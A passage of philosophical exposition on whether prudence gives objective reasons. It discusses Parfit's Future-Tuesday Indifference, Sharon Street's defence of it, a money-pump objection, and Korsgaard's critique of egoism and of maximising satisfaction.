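The owner's friend appealed to something the owner wanted. People often argue instead that a habit is bad for someone's health or happiness, as though that settled the matter whatever the person wanted. Kant treated this kind of advice as hypothetical because he thought that everyone necessarily desires his own happiness. Foot also classed it as hypothetical, but without committing herself to Kant's view that everyone has this desire. If a man doesn't care about his own future, something can be in his interest without being something he wants.

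In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a man with Future-Tuesday Indifference. He cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad as on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it, and once Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. If so, people can be wrong about what to care about without being mistaken about facts or means.

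Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that someone with this attitude need not be making a mistake. In her view, a person's reasons depend on his own values, and the man seems absurd largely because we picture someone like ourselves with one bizarre quirk. A creature whose whole outlook coherently supported the indifference would be very strange, but nothing he valued would imply that he should care about what happens to him on future Tuesdays.

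Parfit's man may still be open to criticism on Street's terms, however. Suppose his operation will hurt slightly on Wednesday, when there is an anaesthetist, and terribly on Tuesday, when there isn't. On Monday he pays £50 to move it from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he dreads the pain and pays £50 to move it back. He has the appointment he started with and is £100 poorer. If he cares about money, he has an instrumental reason to get rid of his indifference. If the hospital allows no second change, he loses only £50 and suffers terribly on Tuesday, which on Monday he foresaw and didn't mind. In that case, anyone who judges by the ends a person has *now*, as MacIntosh does, has to side with Street. Siding with Parfit means accepting at least one objective claim about reasons, though the claim is about prudence rather than right and wrong.

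Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, reaches a similar point without the example about Tuesdays. Many economists and philosophers think both that rationality consists in taking the means to one's ends and that it consists in getting the most satisfaction overall. Korsgaard replies that a principle about means doesn't tell anyone to seek the most satisfaction, or to put it before other ends. Egoists sometimes answer that people "really" want only what is consistent with their happiness. That is true of someone who picks up a glass of white vinegar thinking it is vodka, since she doesn't want to drink vinegar. But an addict who reaches for heroin does want the heroin, and anyone who says he doesn't *really* want it is assuming that he ought not to want it.

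Korsgaard also asks why someone should aim for the most satisfaction overall. If doing so means frustrating one particular desire, that desire seems to have some right to protest, as a person might when others sacrifice her happiness for the general good. This objection challenges every calculation that adds up gains and losses, including the one in which vengefulness came out 5 units worse than forgiveness. The best answer depends on what the units measure. If they measure how the vengeful woman ranks whole lives after considering what each would contain, the total reflects a preference she already has. If they measure only how strongly each desire pulls at her, she needs some further reason to put the total ahead of her desire for revenge.
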